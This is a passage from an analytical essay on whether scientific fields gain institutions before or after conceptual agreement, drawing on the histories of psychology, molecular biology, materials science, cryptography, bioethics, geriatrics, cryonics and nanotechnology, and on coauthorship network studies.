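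The historian Dorothy Ross challenged the sociologists' account in the same journal in 1967, and they replied. Parts of their case are weak. They named five German founders (Wundt, Müller, Franz Brentano, Carl Stumpf and Hermann Ebbinghaus), but only Wundt had made his career in physiology before he moved. The other four came from philosophy. The sociologists allowed for this in their 1966 article by also predicting that young philosophers would borrow methods from a more prestigious field. That prediction is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because both the people who moved and the people who stayed count in its favour.

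Their definition of a founder is also a problem. A researcher qualified only if he had students who became psychologists, so Fechner did not count. A country with no posts for psychologists would have few such students and therefore few founders, whatever the quality of its research. The publication figures avoid this circularity, but they show only that German psychology grew faster, not why. The percentages of people left at the lowest academic rank are only suggestive, because they cover whole medical and philosophical faculties rather than just physiology and philosophy.

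The new occupation was also less separate from philosophy than the theory suggests. German experimental psychologists went on holding philosophy chairs for decades, and Germany had no state diploma in psychology until 1941. In 1913 more than a hundred philosophers signed a petition against giving experimental psychologists any more of these chairs. Wundt opposed splitting the two fields. Kusch (1995), in *Psychologism*, describes the struggle between experimental psychologists and "pure" philosophers for status and institutional power, and argues that its outcome was not inevitable. That struggle, as well as the ideas themselves, may have shaped the distinction philosophers now draw between their subject and psychology.

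Even so, psychology fits the institution-first pattern fairly well if we count existing institutions and not only psychology's own. Existing philosophy posts brought experimenters together before psychology had posts of its own. The philosopher John Greenwood likewise credits German universities' openness to new disciplines. But the result was a community with shared methods, which falls short of conceptual maturity. Ben-David and Collins acknowledged that psychology arguably still lacked a central theory in 1966, and claimed only that a new discipline needs minimal agreement on its boundaries and methods.

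### Molecular biology

In the United States, the Rockefeller Foundation alone paid for much of the early work in molecular biology. *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, an account by the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, credits the Foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field". The same account implies that the mathematician Warren Weaver ran the Foundation's natural sciences division from its creation in 1928. Another Philanthropy Roundtable account dates his appointment to 1932 and the start of his biology programme to 1933, which fits the rest of the record better.

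Weaver thought that biology lagged behind physics and chemistry because biologists lacked precise instruments, so he paid physicists, chemists and mathematicians to work on biological problems with their own tools. Rheinberger, in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, says that Weaver's main interests were proteins and genetics. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that Weaver renamed the programme twice, from "vital essences" to "experimental biology" and then, in 1938, to "molecular biology". Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, says that Weaver was the first to use "molecular biology" for a broad research programme, and that he described the work at that point as "a small salient in biological research".

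The field therefore had a dedicated budget and a name well before it had its best-known results. James Watson and Francis Crick published the double-helix structure of DNA in 1953, and biologists worked out the genetic code between 1961 and 1966. But most of the institutions that made molecular biology a discipline came after the double helix, including the *Journal of Molecular Biology* in 1959 and the European Molecular Biology Organization in 1964. Recognition came twenty years before the double helix if we date it by the first grant, but six years after if we date it by the first specialist journal.

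It is much harder to say whether the early money produced the later ideas. The Foundation's natural sciences section awarded more than 90 million dollars between 1932 and 1959, much of it for biology. The historian Lily Kay counted 18 Nobel prizes for molecular biology, broadly defined, between 1953 and 1965, and found that 17 went to scientists whom the Foundation had supported under Weaver. Her count doesn't settle the question, because a funder that supports most of the promising people in a field will have supported most of its prizewinners, even if all of them would have succeeded without the money. Nor does it show how many grants led nowhere.

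In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am disputed the usual story. She accepted that the Foundation had hastened the use of physical and chemical methods in the life sciences, but denied that it had directly helped to build molecular biology's identity as a discipline. A grant for an X-ray machine may help scientists take better pictures of proteins without persuading anyone that proteins and genes belong to one new subject. Abir-Am also studied work that the Foundation chose not to back, such as an institute that the biochemist Joseph Needham and his colleagues wanted in Cambridge to study the physics and chemistry of how organisms take shape. A patron can influence a field by refusing to fund work, and a list of prizewinners will not show those refusals.

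Olby was among the historians who answered Abir-Am in *Social Studies of Science* in 1984. He defended Weaver's support for William Astbury, who studied the structure of fibres with X-rays in Leeds, and for the chemist Linus Pauling in California. Pauling worked out a basic structure of proteins, the alpha helix, in 1951, and Watson and Crick copied his method of building models. Max Perutz's protein research in Cambridge, where Watson and Crick later worked, had received Rockefeller money since 1939. Abir-Am titled her reply "Beyond Deterministic Sociology and Apologetic History", rejecting both the view that money determines science and the habit of writing history to make patrons look good.

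Both sides can be partly right. Weaver's money paid for instruments and for people who knew how to use them, several of whom produced results that the later field relied on. But his programme did not specify the genetic code, which became one of the field's central problems. If Abir-Am is right, historians also have to stop describing molecular biology as the solution to problems defined in advance. Her argument is convincing about the field's identity, since Weaver's name for it preceded its journal by two decades. It is less convincing as a reason to doubt that he hastened the results, because X-ray studies of large molecules needed expensive equipment for many years before they produced much.

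The joint pattern therefore fits best. Physicists and chemists already had techniques that worked, Weaver paid to extend them to biology, and the resulting discoveries helped the field win the journal and the permanent posts. The effect of Weaver's funding is the least certain part of this account, because we do not know how many of his grantees would have found the money elsewhere.

### Materials science

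Materials science is a clearer case of recognition before agreement. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials worried that a poor understanding of metals, ceramics and other materials was holding back missiles and aircraft. The National Academies' *Appendix 7C* reports that officials attributed the problem to a shortage of trained people, laboratory space and equipment. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), founded within the Defense Department in 1958, responded by paying universities to set up interdisciplinary laboratories. The agency, now called DARPA, announced the first three on 11 July 1960, at Cornell, Northwestern and the University of Pennsylvania, and nine more soon followed.

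The idea came partly from outside Washington. Pennsylvania State University and the Carnegie Institute of Technology had proposed similar funding in 1957, according to *“Materials” Education* (2013), and executives at Bell Laboratories and General Electric also pushed for it. Mody and Martin (2020), in *Materials Science*, add that Arthur von Hippel had promoted such collaboration at MIT since the 1940s. But they conclude that these efforts were too weak to start a lasting movement and that administrators built the field from the top down.

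An ARPA memo from 1962 supports them. The agency told the universities that they had largely defined "material sciences" themselves, by listing in their proposals the researchers they considered its core. Departments quickly adopted the name. Stanford renamed its metallurgy department "materials science" in 1961, becoming the second university in the world to use the name, and by 1970 about 28 American departments had it in their titles.

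*Materials science and engineering*, by the historian Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent, examines how far a common subject followed from ARPA's funding of the laboratories. ARPA spent 157.9 million dollars on them between 1961 and 1970, and the numbers of publications and higher degrees rose dramatically. But some major achievements, such as the transistor, came before the programme, and she concludes that ARPA "rode a wave". The field also adopted mature ideas from neighbouring fields. Physicists and metallurgists had already worked out how the arrangement of atoms in a crystal, and the defects in it, affect a metal's strength, so the laboratories only had to extend this knowledge to other materials.

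They were slow to do so. When the National Science Foundation took over the laboratories in 1972, its reviewers found that much of the research was not about materials and much of it was not interdisciplinary. Pennsylvania's laboratory had produced few papers with authors from different disciplines. In 1976 the journal *Materials Science and Engineering* marked its tenth anniversary with a survey of the field, and nearly 80 per cent of the contributions were about metals and alloys. Two essays covered polymers and one ceramics.

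Whitley's theory predicts faster convergence under one powerful funder because researchers must satisfy a single committee, project by project. This mechanism was mostly absent under ARPA, which gave each university a block of money and left local staff a good deal of control over how to use it. Mody and Martin show that local circumstances largely decided which discipline dominated each laboratory.

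Materials scientists did eventually develop a common framework, and they now analyse any material by relating its structure, properties, processing and performance in use. Bensaude-Vincent found the earliest diagram of these four elements in the plan for a new MIT centre that opened in February 1980, twenty years after the first ARPA laboratories. She attributes the new emphasis on processing and performance to industrial competition from Japan. But a 1975 National Academy of Sciences report, which she also quotes, had already defined the field as relating the composition, structure and processing of materials to "their properties and uses". The main elements were therefore in place before Japanese competition became the field's chief concern, so that competition probably did more to spread the framework than to create it.

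The framework has only partly unified materials science. Bensaude-Vincent surveyed several dozen textbooks and found a small shared core, followed by chapters drawn from separate specialties. Few people in the field called themselves materials scientists. But a shared curriculum and a shared professional identity are demanding tests for a field that combined disciplines with strong identities of their own. By about 2010, one could reasonably argue that materials science had become a discipline by integrating older ones.

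Materials science fits the institution-first pattern. ARPA and the universities created laboratories and departments before researchers agreed on what made it a single subject, and academics later worked this out while defending and expanding those institutions. Universities also agreed to drop "metallurgy" from department names, despite violent objections, partly because enrolments had fallen sharply and they hoped the new name would attract more applicants.

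Mody and Martin compare materials science with cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback. Cybernetics also drew on several disciplines and had wealthy patrons, including the Macy and Ford foundations. Its founders began with a shared idea, that animals, machines and societies have common patterns of control, but cybernetics faded while materials science lasted. This is good evidence that an appealing idea and foundation money do not guarantee that a discipline will last. It is weaker evidence that materials science lasted because of its buildings and departments, since the American defence and electronics industries also employed its graduates.

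### Cryptography

Cryptographers had their founding results before they had a regular open conference. Until the 1970s, governments kept most advanced work on codes secret. The main exception was Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of secrecy, published in 1949, but university researchers still had few colleagues in the field and almost no specialist venues.

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published *New Directions in Cryptography*. With earlier systems, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages, which was impractical for strangers on a computer network. Diffie and Hellman showed how two people could create a shared key through messages that anyone could read. Both people know a large prime number *p* and a number *g*. One chooses a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g*ᵃ is divided by *p*, and the other does the same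 with a secret number *b*. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and divides by *p*. Both get the same remainder, that of *g*ᵃᵇ, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper sees both messages, but nobody has published a practical way to calculate the key from them on ordinary computers when the numbers are large and well chosen.

In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a practical public-key system for encryption and digital signatures, based on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. They published it in full in February 1978. Ralph Merkle, who had worked on the problem independently since 1974, published his own approach two months later. Researchers now had model results and many questions about how to attack and extend them, which is close to what Kuhn meant by a paradigm.

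Cryptographers then set up their own institutions. The first CRYPTO conference met in Santa Barbara in 1981, and a 1982 workshop in Germany became the first of the Eurocrypt series. The International Association for Cryptologic Research grew out of David Chaum's initiative at the 1982 CRYPTO meeting, and the *Journal of Cryptology* began in 1988. An earlier journal, *Cryptologia*, gave much of its space to the history of codes, and it too began after the 1976 paper, in 1977.

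James Ellis proposed the basic idea of public-key encryption in 1970, in classified research at the British intelligence agency GCHQ. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a version of the Rivest–Shamir–Adleman system in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the Diffie–Hellman method of agreeing on a key soon afterwards. The British government did not disclose any of this work until December 1997. We could therefore date public-key cryptography to 1970, when Ellis first thought of it, or to 1976, when outside researchers could first build on it.

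The later date matters more for the history of the open field, because there is no sign that Diffie, Hellman or the MIT researchers knew of the British work. But the earlier British discovery supports part of what Ben-David and Collins said about psychology. GCHQ had the ideas, salaried mathematicians and an obvious use for secret communication, but no public field grew from its discovery because its staff could not publish or train outside students.

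The open researchers also depended on institutions, but in other fields. Hellman taught electrical engineering at Stanford, and he and Diffie published their paper in an information theory journal. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman worked at MIT and published in a general computing journal. They did not need a cryptography department, because referees in neighbouring fields could follow their mathematics.

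Commercial demand and a public dispute could also have drawn researchers into cryptography, even without a new theory. Banks and other businesses were starting to send valuable data between computers, and in 1975 the American government published a proposed encryption standard that Diffie and Hellman criticised for its short key. But these causes can hardly explain the form the field took, since so much of the work at the early conferences developed or attacked the public-key ideas.

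But cryptography was not fully mature when its conference began. Early researchers often called a system secure because they had failed to break it. In 1982 Shamir broke the basic version of a public-key system that Merkle and Hellman had published four years earlier. The same year, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali presented a formal definition of secure encryption, published in full in 1984, which required that an eavesdropper learn essentially nothing useful about a message. Cryptographers increasingly proved that anyone who broke a system could also solve a recognised hard problem. This standard of proof developed while the conferences and the association were growing, so the field's methods matured alongside its recognition, although its founding results came first.

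### What one history can settle

A well-documented history can establish the order of events, which can rule out some explanations but cannot by itself confirm one. The *Journal of Cryptology* cannot have produced a discovery made twelve years before its first issue. The Rockefeller programme came before the discovery of the double helix, but that does not show that Watson and Crick needed the programme.

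A history can also show how a mechanism worked, if the historian has evidence for each step. For Wundt, the steps were a failed application, a move to another faculty and then a laboratory there. For materials science, they were an ARPA memo in which a list of grant applicants served as a definition of the subject and, years later, attempts to say what those applicants had in common. Such evidence is much better than a pair of dates, but it doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Comparisons with other countries answer that question only partly, because Germany and France differed in far more than their supply of philosophy chairs, and Ben-David and Collins had only one country in which the discipline first took off.

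Four histories are hardly enough to show how common a pattern is. Suppose, for simplicity, that only cryptography counts as concept-first and that historians picked the four fields at random. The chance of finding exactly one concept-first field among the four would be 25 per cent if half of all fields were concept-first, and 29 per cent if only a tenth were. The four cases therefore barely help us choose between these very different possibilities. Historians also did not pick the fields at random, since all four survived.

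These histories can still disprove a rule that allows no exceptions. Researchers in cryptography produced the field's founding results without a journal or department of their own, and universities created dozens of materials science departments before the members of those departments shared a framework.

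## Fields built by funders: bioethics, geriatrics, nanotechnology and cryonics

Weaver's programme at the Rockefeller Foundation was an early case of field-building, which is deliberate spending and organising to enlarge a young field. Other donors have tried it since, and *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) compares several of their attempts. Muehlhauser wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (now called Coefficient Giving) that expected to apply the lessons first to its work on the risks of advanced AI.

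Muehlhauser picked cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as the organisation saw it in mid-2016, and partly because good histories of them existed. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly. He spent much less time on the other seven: cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, geriatrics, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, environmentalism and animal advocacy. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and relied mainly on one book. He warned that his impressions of these seven were even more likely to be wrong than his account of bioethics.

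His main finding was that people have already tried most of the "obvious" methods of building a field, and that these methods "often work". For an academic field, they include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals. He also found that fields differ hugely in how much of their growth comes from deliberate effort rather than outside events, which makes it harder to judge how well the methods work. If a donor pays for a conference and a scandal then makes its subject urgent, the conference will look like a good investment whether or not it helped the field grow.

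### How American doctors lost medical ethics

Until the 1960s, Americans generally treated doctors as the authorities on medical ethics. But from 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles privately, according to Robert Baker's *Before Bioethics* (2013), the history Muehlhauser found most compelling.

New treatments then raised questions that doctors could not easily settle on their own. In the early 1960s a Seattle hospital had 17 places for long-term kidney dialysis and far more candidates. A committee of mostly lay people chose among them based on factors including income, marital status and "future potential" (Aulisio, 2016, *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?*). In 1972 the *New York Times* revealed that government researchers in Tuskegee had deceived African American men with syphilis and left them untreated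 for decades.

Many doctors saw ethical analysis as a distraction from medicine, but they did not want outsiders to do it either. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a national commission to study the ethics of new medical technology. The surgeon Christiaan Barnard, who had just performed the first human heart transplant, told him that such a commission would be "an insult to your doctors". Mondale's proposal passed in 1973.

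By then theologians, philosophers and lawyers were working on these questions full time, many of them paid by foundations. Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center in 1969 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, two private donors and a federal agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities. They expected at most five staff and a yearly budget below 500,000 dollars. By the end of the 1970s they had 15 staff, a yearly budget of nearly a million dollars and the field's leading journal, the *Hastings Center Report*. The Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, which opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser estimated that the early funders spent only 10 to 20 million dollars in total up to 1980.

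Scholars at the Kennedy Institute wrote the texts that defined bioethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress began *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1975 and published it in 1979. The book organises medical ethics around four principles: respect for a patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. While working on it, Beauchamp drafted the Belmont Report, a federal commission's statement of the ethics of research on human subjects. Publishers had no market for a textbook until medical schools required ethics courses. When the schools began to require them, according to Baker, teachers found *Principles* ready to use, and doctors learned to discuss ethics in the bioethicists' terms.

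The first centre opened ten years before the book, which fits the institution-first pattern. But bioethics also fits Mullins's model, despite its early foundation money, because its researchers had a network before they had regular posts. The historian Albert Jonsen called the 1960s "the decade of conferences", and by 1970 the participants had published many volumes of proceedings. One participant, James Gustafson, had asked for permanent centres because conferences could define disagreements but not resolve them.

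### How fast bioethics spread

According to figures Muehlhauser quotes from Baker, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey in 1972 required a course in medical ethics. In 1984, 84 per cent did.

The second figure is probably a mistake. Baker almost certainly had in mind a 1985 study which found that 84 per cent of schools had some form of "human values" teaching in the first two years, but a school could teach human values without requiring an ethics course. An encyclopedia article, *Bioethics Education*, and *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* both describe the 84 per cent figure this way, and both report that only 43 of 127 schools had separate required ethics courses in 1989.

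Two later surveys found much higher shares. *Ethics education in US medical schools*, a study of syllabi, found that 69 of 87 responding schools required a formal ethics course. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Ethics Education in U.S. Medical Schools Curricula* (2022) appears to date this result to 2002. The most recent survey, *Ethics education in US allopathic medical schools*, had a response rate of only 39 per cent.

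| Year | What the survey counted | Medical schools |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Required course in medical ethics | 0 of 94 |
| 1974 | Any required teaching of medical ethics | 6 of 107 |
| 1985 | "Human values" teaching in the first two years | 84 per cent |
| 1989 | Separate required course | 43 of 127 (34 per cent) |
| 2000 | Separate required course | 46 of 125 (37 per cent) |
| About 2002 | Required formal course | 69 of 87 (79 per cent) |
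| 2022 | Mandatory introductory course | 54 of 61 (89 per cent) |

The apparent jump between 2000 and 2002 probably comes from different definitions, because 104 schools in 2000 taught ethics within another required course. Separate required courses therefore spread from no schools to about a third of them in 17 years, which is still fast for a new subject. The schools' accrediting body had also added ethics to its standards in 1985, so schools had a reason to teach it whether or not foundations funded research.

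The courses had little in common. The 58 syllabi in the 2002 study listed 1,191 different readings, and only eight appeared at more than six schools. Physicians and ethicists had agreed on a basic curriculum of seven items in 1985, but they left out abortion and access to health care because they could not agree on them. Philosophers still disagreed about whether ethical reasoning in medicine should start from principles or from particular cases. Bioethics had won a place in most medical schools when its ideas had only partly matured.

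Baker's figures for hospital ethics committees, which advise on difficult treatment decisions, need a similar correction. He wrote that 4.3 per cent of larger hospitals had a committee in a 1983 survey, and that 60 per cent of hospitals had one two years later. But Heitman (1995), in *Institutional Ethics Committees*, attributes the 60 per cent to a different series of surveys, which found committees in 26 per cent of responding hospitals in 1983. The share in that series slightly more than doubled, while Baker's figures imply a fourteenfold rise. Even the doubling is uncertain, because the same surveys found fewer committees in non-teaching hospitals in 1985 than in 1983. The long-term growth is clear, since Aulisio reports that more than 90 per cent of hospitals had committees by the late 1990s.

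Courts and regulators contributed much to this growth. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the father of Karen Quinlan, an unconscious patient, to have her respirator withdrawn, and said that such decisions should involve an ethics committee. The judges mistakenly assumed that hospitals commonly had one. In 1983 federal officials issued rules against withholding treatment from severely impaired newborns, and associations of hospitals and paediatricians proposed local committees as an alternative to federal supervision. From 1992, hospitals needed a committee or an equivalent to keep their accreditation.

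Maryland began requiring hospitals to have committees in 1987, which allows a rough test of the effect of legal pressure. Two years later, 55 of 63 surveyed hospitals there had one, compared with 29 of 114 in Virginia and 14 of 18 in the District of Columbia, where the law did not apply. Since committees were also common in the District, the law probably explains only part of the difference between Maryland and Virginia.

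### Money or a vacant territory

Baker used Europe to argue that American doctors lost control of medical ethics because they had neglected it. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their medical societies kept their authority over ethical questions. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had no part in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients without protest from bioethicists. In America, officials who wanted ethical advice had to look outside organised medicine. Abbott's theory of competing professions would predict this, since newcomers should find it easier to win a task that its current holders barely perform.

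The comparison is good evidence that new technology alone did not create American bioethics. But it cannot separate the effect of doctors' neglect of ethics from the effect of foundation money, because the United States had both. To do that, we would need a country where doctors neglected ethics but foundations did not fund it, or one where foundations funded centres but doctors kept control. Historians would find this hard to study. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey wrote in 2008 that they knew of no data for a proper analysis of bioethics funding even within the United States.

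The American Medical Association had left ethics to individual doctors for more than sixty years before anyone called themselves a bioethicist, so the lack of an established field was not enough to create one. Bioethics also did not depend on its early foundations for long. Callahan recalled that none of the large foundations that had supported the Hastings Center regularly gave bioethics grants after the 1980s, but hospitals went on creating ethics committees through the 1990s. The money probably mattered most in the 1970s, when it ensured that trained people and finished texts were available as courts, commissions and medical schools began to ask for them. Fox and Swazey thought it "highly likely" that bioethics would have been "stillborn" without money from foundations and federal agencies. Muehlhauser concluded more cautiously that it would have grown much more slowly.

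Baker's contrast also weakens over time. The philosopher Mary Warnock's 1984 report on embryo research framed the later British debate, according to BioEdge's *New book chronicles history of British bioethics*. Duncan Wilson's *The making of British bioethics*, the book covered in that article, describes British bioethicists as influential experts who emerged through both political concerns and the aims of particular professional groups. British doctors still had the authority that had kept outsiders away from dialysis, but it did not keep outsiders away from embryo research.

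Teaching shows a similar delay. *Teaching medical ethics and medical professionalism* reports that Britain's General Medical Council recommended in 1993 that medical schools cover ethical and legal issues. Schildmann, Bruns and colleagues (2017) found in *History, Theory and Ethics of Medicine* that Germany made a combined course in the three fields compulsory only in 2003, and that at least 19 medical faculties had a chair in the subject by 2014. The vacant territory in America may therefore have affected when bioethics won recognition, and who won it, more than whether the field was recognized at all.

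### Publicity before results

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology were Muehlhauser's two clearest examples of slow growth. Cryonicists preserve people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. The practice began in the 1960s, but cryonicists had preserved only about 250 people by the mid-2010s. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines, called assemblers, that would bond atoms together precisely to build almost any object physical law allows.

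According to Muehlhauser, advocates of cryonics and nanotechnology wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work. They also dismissed scientists in the closest fields, cryobiology and chemistry, who might otherwise have supplied recruits and helped them get grants. Those scientists resented the publicity and responded with boundary-work to keep the newcomers out. Some wrongly suspected the publicity had brought in a lot of money.

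Cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, and they changed their societies' rules to keep more cryonicists from joining. The cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. Most of this account comes from Mike Darwin, a cryonicist who had reason to stress his opponents' hostility.

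Muehlhauser was very unsure that any of this slowed either field. Doubts about whether cryonic revival and molecular assemblers are possible might entirely explain the slow growth, and might also explain the hostility. Scientists who think a claim is false have a reason to object to publicity for it, even when its advocates are polite.

Another of his cases, law and economics, counts against a simple rule that rudeness keeps a new field from being accepted. The field, which uses economic reasoning to study legal rules, began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Douglas Baird, later dean of the law school there, recalled that scholars like Richard Posner would spend six weeks on family law and then write articles saying that everyone in it was "100 percent wrong". The family lawyers replied that they were only 80 percent wrong. Still, by the 1980s the field was becoming part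 of mainstream legal scholarship.

Posner's colleagues could check his arguments immediately, whereas nobody could show a working molecular assembler. The law and economics movement also had an unusually good organiser in Henry Manne, and 40 per cent of federal judges had attended his economics seminars by 1990. The John M. Olin Foundation began funding programmes at leading law schools in the early 1980s, after three decades of work on the ideas. In Muehlhauser's cases, then, criticising neighbouring fields seems to have done much less harm to researchers who had results to offer.

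### Who kept the name "nanotechnology"

A great deal of public money followed Drexler's advocacy, but it did not go to his own programme. The journalist Ed Regis described two setbacks in December 2003. *Chemical and Engineering News* published an exchange of letters in which the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley told Drexler that molecular assembly was impossible. Two days later, President George W. Bush signed a law that allocated 3.7 billion dollars to nanotechnology research. In the preceding months the bill had seemed likely to make Drexler's ideas a national priority, but it set aside nothing for molecular manufacturing. Most of the money went to developing new materials with variations on conventional chemistry, which is most of what people now call nanotechnology.

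The first large grants for "nanotechnology" therefore do not mark the recognition of molecular nanotechnology. Drexler inspired the field, but when the government offered funding, chemists and materials scientists had more feasible projects to put under its name. The funding fits the concept-first pattern in that it went to people whose methods already worked. The founders of any field with an attractive name and few results may likewise persuade a government that their subject matters, then find that an established neighbouring field is better placed to get the money.

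### Thirty years of money for geriatrics

Geriatrics, the medical care of old people, was already an established field when the John A. Hartford Foundation took it up. By the early 1980s it had its own journals, textbooks and professional societies in the United States, but it was small compared with the number of people who would soon need it. The foundation gave up most of its other interests to concentrate on geriatrics, and by 2012 it had made 560 geriatrics grants worth $451 million. Even after adjusting for inflation, this is several times what the early funders spent on bioethics.

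The foundation paid for research centres, doctoral students, new curricula and the training of doctors, nurses and social workers, including those who would train others. It also worked with its grantees to get questions about geriatrics into medical licensing examinations. Medical schools want their students to pass, so each new question gave them a reason to teach the subject. Adding exam questions only works once a field has a body of knowledge, and geriatrics had one before the foundation began funding it.

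Muehlhauser had "little doubt" that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the foundation. He ranked it among the most important actors in the field, perhaps second only to the Veterans Administration. He also reported that some of its grants had disappointing results and that it was hard to judge how efficiently it had spent the money. His main sources were one conversation and the foundation's own annual report, and he gave no figures for how many geriatricians it trained or for any resulting improvement in old people's care.

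Geriatrics is reasonable evidence that long-term funding can enlarge a specialty, but very weak evidence about whether institutions can produce agreement, because the field already had textbooks when the funding began.

### What hand-picked cases can support

Muehlhauser wrote "often" without counting how many donors had tried the obvious methods or how many of them had failed, and he drew partly on cases he did not describe. He also preferred cases with good written histories, which favoured fields that had grown large enough for somebody to write about them. Including cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which grew slowly, reduces this survivorship bias, but two fields cannot represent all the young fields that donors have supported.

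He also had no comparison group. Suppose donors fund workshops and professorships in ten young fields and six grow. If six out of ten similar fields without donors also grew, the money made no difference to the number that succeeded. Environmentalism suggests that this is possible, at least for political movements. The first Earth Day in 1970 involved about 12,000 local events across the United States, and large donors seem to have supported very few of them.

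The cases differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. American bioethicists had generous donors, a neglected subject and courts that wanted advice, while cryonicists had little money, hostility from neighbouring fields and a central claim that most scientists doubted. Any one of these differences might account for much of the gap in how the two fields fared. Donors also choose what to support, and Muehlhauser thought neoliberalism had attracted so much money largely because its policies benefited big businesses and their owners.

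Choosing cases that resemble AI risk research makes their lessons more likely to carry over. But the resemblance was Open Philanthropy's own impression in 2016. A funder who expected computer scientists to welcome the newcomers might have looked to bioethics, and one who expected hostility might have looked to cryonics.

The comparison shows that donors can usefully support a field before its members agree. The Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute trained people and produced influential texts while bioethicists were still arguing about their methods. The comparison also gives donors good reason to find out who already works on a subject, and whether those people are likely to ignore the newcomers, join them or shut them out.

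## Statistical studies of how fields form and what money changes

Researchers with large databases of papers and grants can apply the same measure to many fields, and a few have found comparison groups good enough to test for causation. Their evidence is broader than a historian's but cruder, because a database records who wrote with whom and who cited whom, but not whether they agreed.

### When scattered groups join up

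Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, followed eight research subjects from their earliest papers. For each subject they drew a network in which every author is a point, and a link joins any two authors who have written a paper together on it. In most of the subjects the links multiplied faster than the authors, according to the formula

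links = *A* × (authors)ᵅ

where *A* and α are constants that differ from field to field. If α is 1, the average author has the same number of links however large the field becomes. If α is greater than 1, the average author gains links as the field grows.

Suppose a field grows from 100 authors and 150 links to 1,000 authors and 2,400 links. Authors have increased tenfold and links 16-fold, so 10ᵅ = 16, and α is log 16 / log 10, or about 1.2. Since each link joins two people, the average author now has nearly five co-authors instead of three. But the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of authors, so the share of pairs who have written together has fallen from about 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Even in a field with a high α, most pairs of members have never worked together.

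The more important change is in the shape of the network. Early on, the authors form many small, unconnected groups. Once the average author has enough co-authors, the groups begin to join, and soon most authors belong to one large component, where a chain of co-authors connects any two members. Physicists call a similar change percolation.

*The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), the project report that preceded the article, lists α for each field. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) gives estimates of how many authors most of these fields had when their groups joined up. The third column below is calculated from α.

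| Field | α | Rise in links per author when the number of authors doubles | Authors when the groups joined up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | 30 per cent | 114 |
| String theory | 1.36 | 28 per cent | 915 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | 16 per cent | 228 |
| Quantum computing | 1.21 | 16 per cent | 171 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | 13 per cent | 157 |
| Prions and scrapie | 1.12 | 9 per cent | 61 |
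| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | 4 per cent | 18 |
| Cold fusion | 0.99 | None | Never |

Only cold fusion never formed a single connected network of authors. In 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, but most laboratories that tried could not reproduce the result. The field's size does not explain its scattered network, because the 2008 database had more authors on cold fusion (1,637) than on H5N1 influenza (1,281), which did form a connected network.

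Some of the dates suggest that ideas came before collaboration. Quantum computing grew slightly for years without its collaboration network becoming denser, which Bettencourt and Kaiser attributed to the lack of a unified conceptual framework before 1994–95. String theorists and prion researchers also became better connected after conceptual advances in the early 1980s. Kuhn would have predicted roughly this order, with a shared achievement coming before an organised community.

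But the network's shape also depends on academic jobs. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggested that postdoctoral researchers create many of the links between groups, because they move to a new laboratory every few years and write papers in each one. Biomedical postdocs stay about a third longer in each post than those in physics and astronomy, which might be why the biomedical networks became denser more slowly. If this is right, α partly measures how often young researchers change laboratories, which they can do only if somebody pays them. Cold fusion researchers may have stayed in separate groups because their results failed, because few departments would hire their students, or for both reasons, and one failed field is not enough evidence to tell which.

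H5N1 influenza research is the hardest case for inferring ideas from a coauthorship network. Its groups had joined up by the time the field had 18 authors, yet Bettencourt and Kaiser doubted that it had produced concepts or techniques that distinguished it from research on other strains of influenza. They thought fear of a pandemic had driven its growth. Medical papers often have many authors, so a few papers can connect a small field whether or not its members share ideas. Bettencourt and Kaiser also mention that all American patents, and the whole of a large preprint archive, may undergo similar transitions, although neither is a single field. A connected network is therefore at best a necessary condition for a successful field.

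The carbon nanotube database had 25,464 authors in the 2008 report but only 4,190 in the 2015 paper, even though the paper covered six more years. The influenza database grew from 1,281 authors to 66,629. Yet each field's α was exactly the same in both publications. Either α barely depends on where one draws a field's boundary, or at least one of the tables contains an error.

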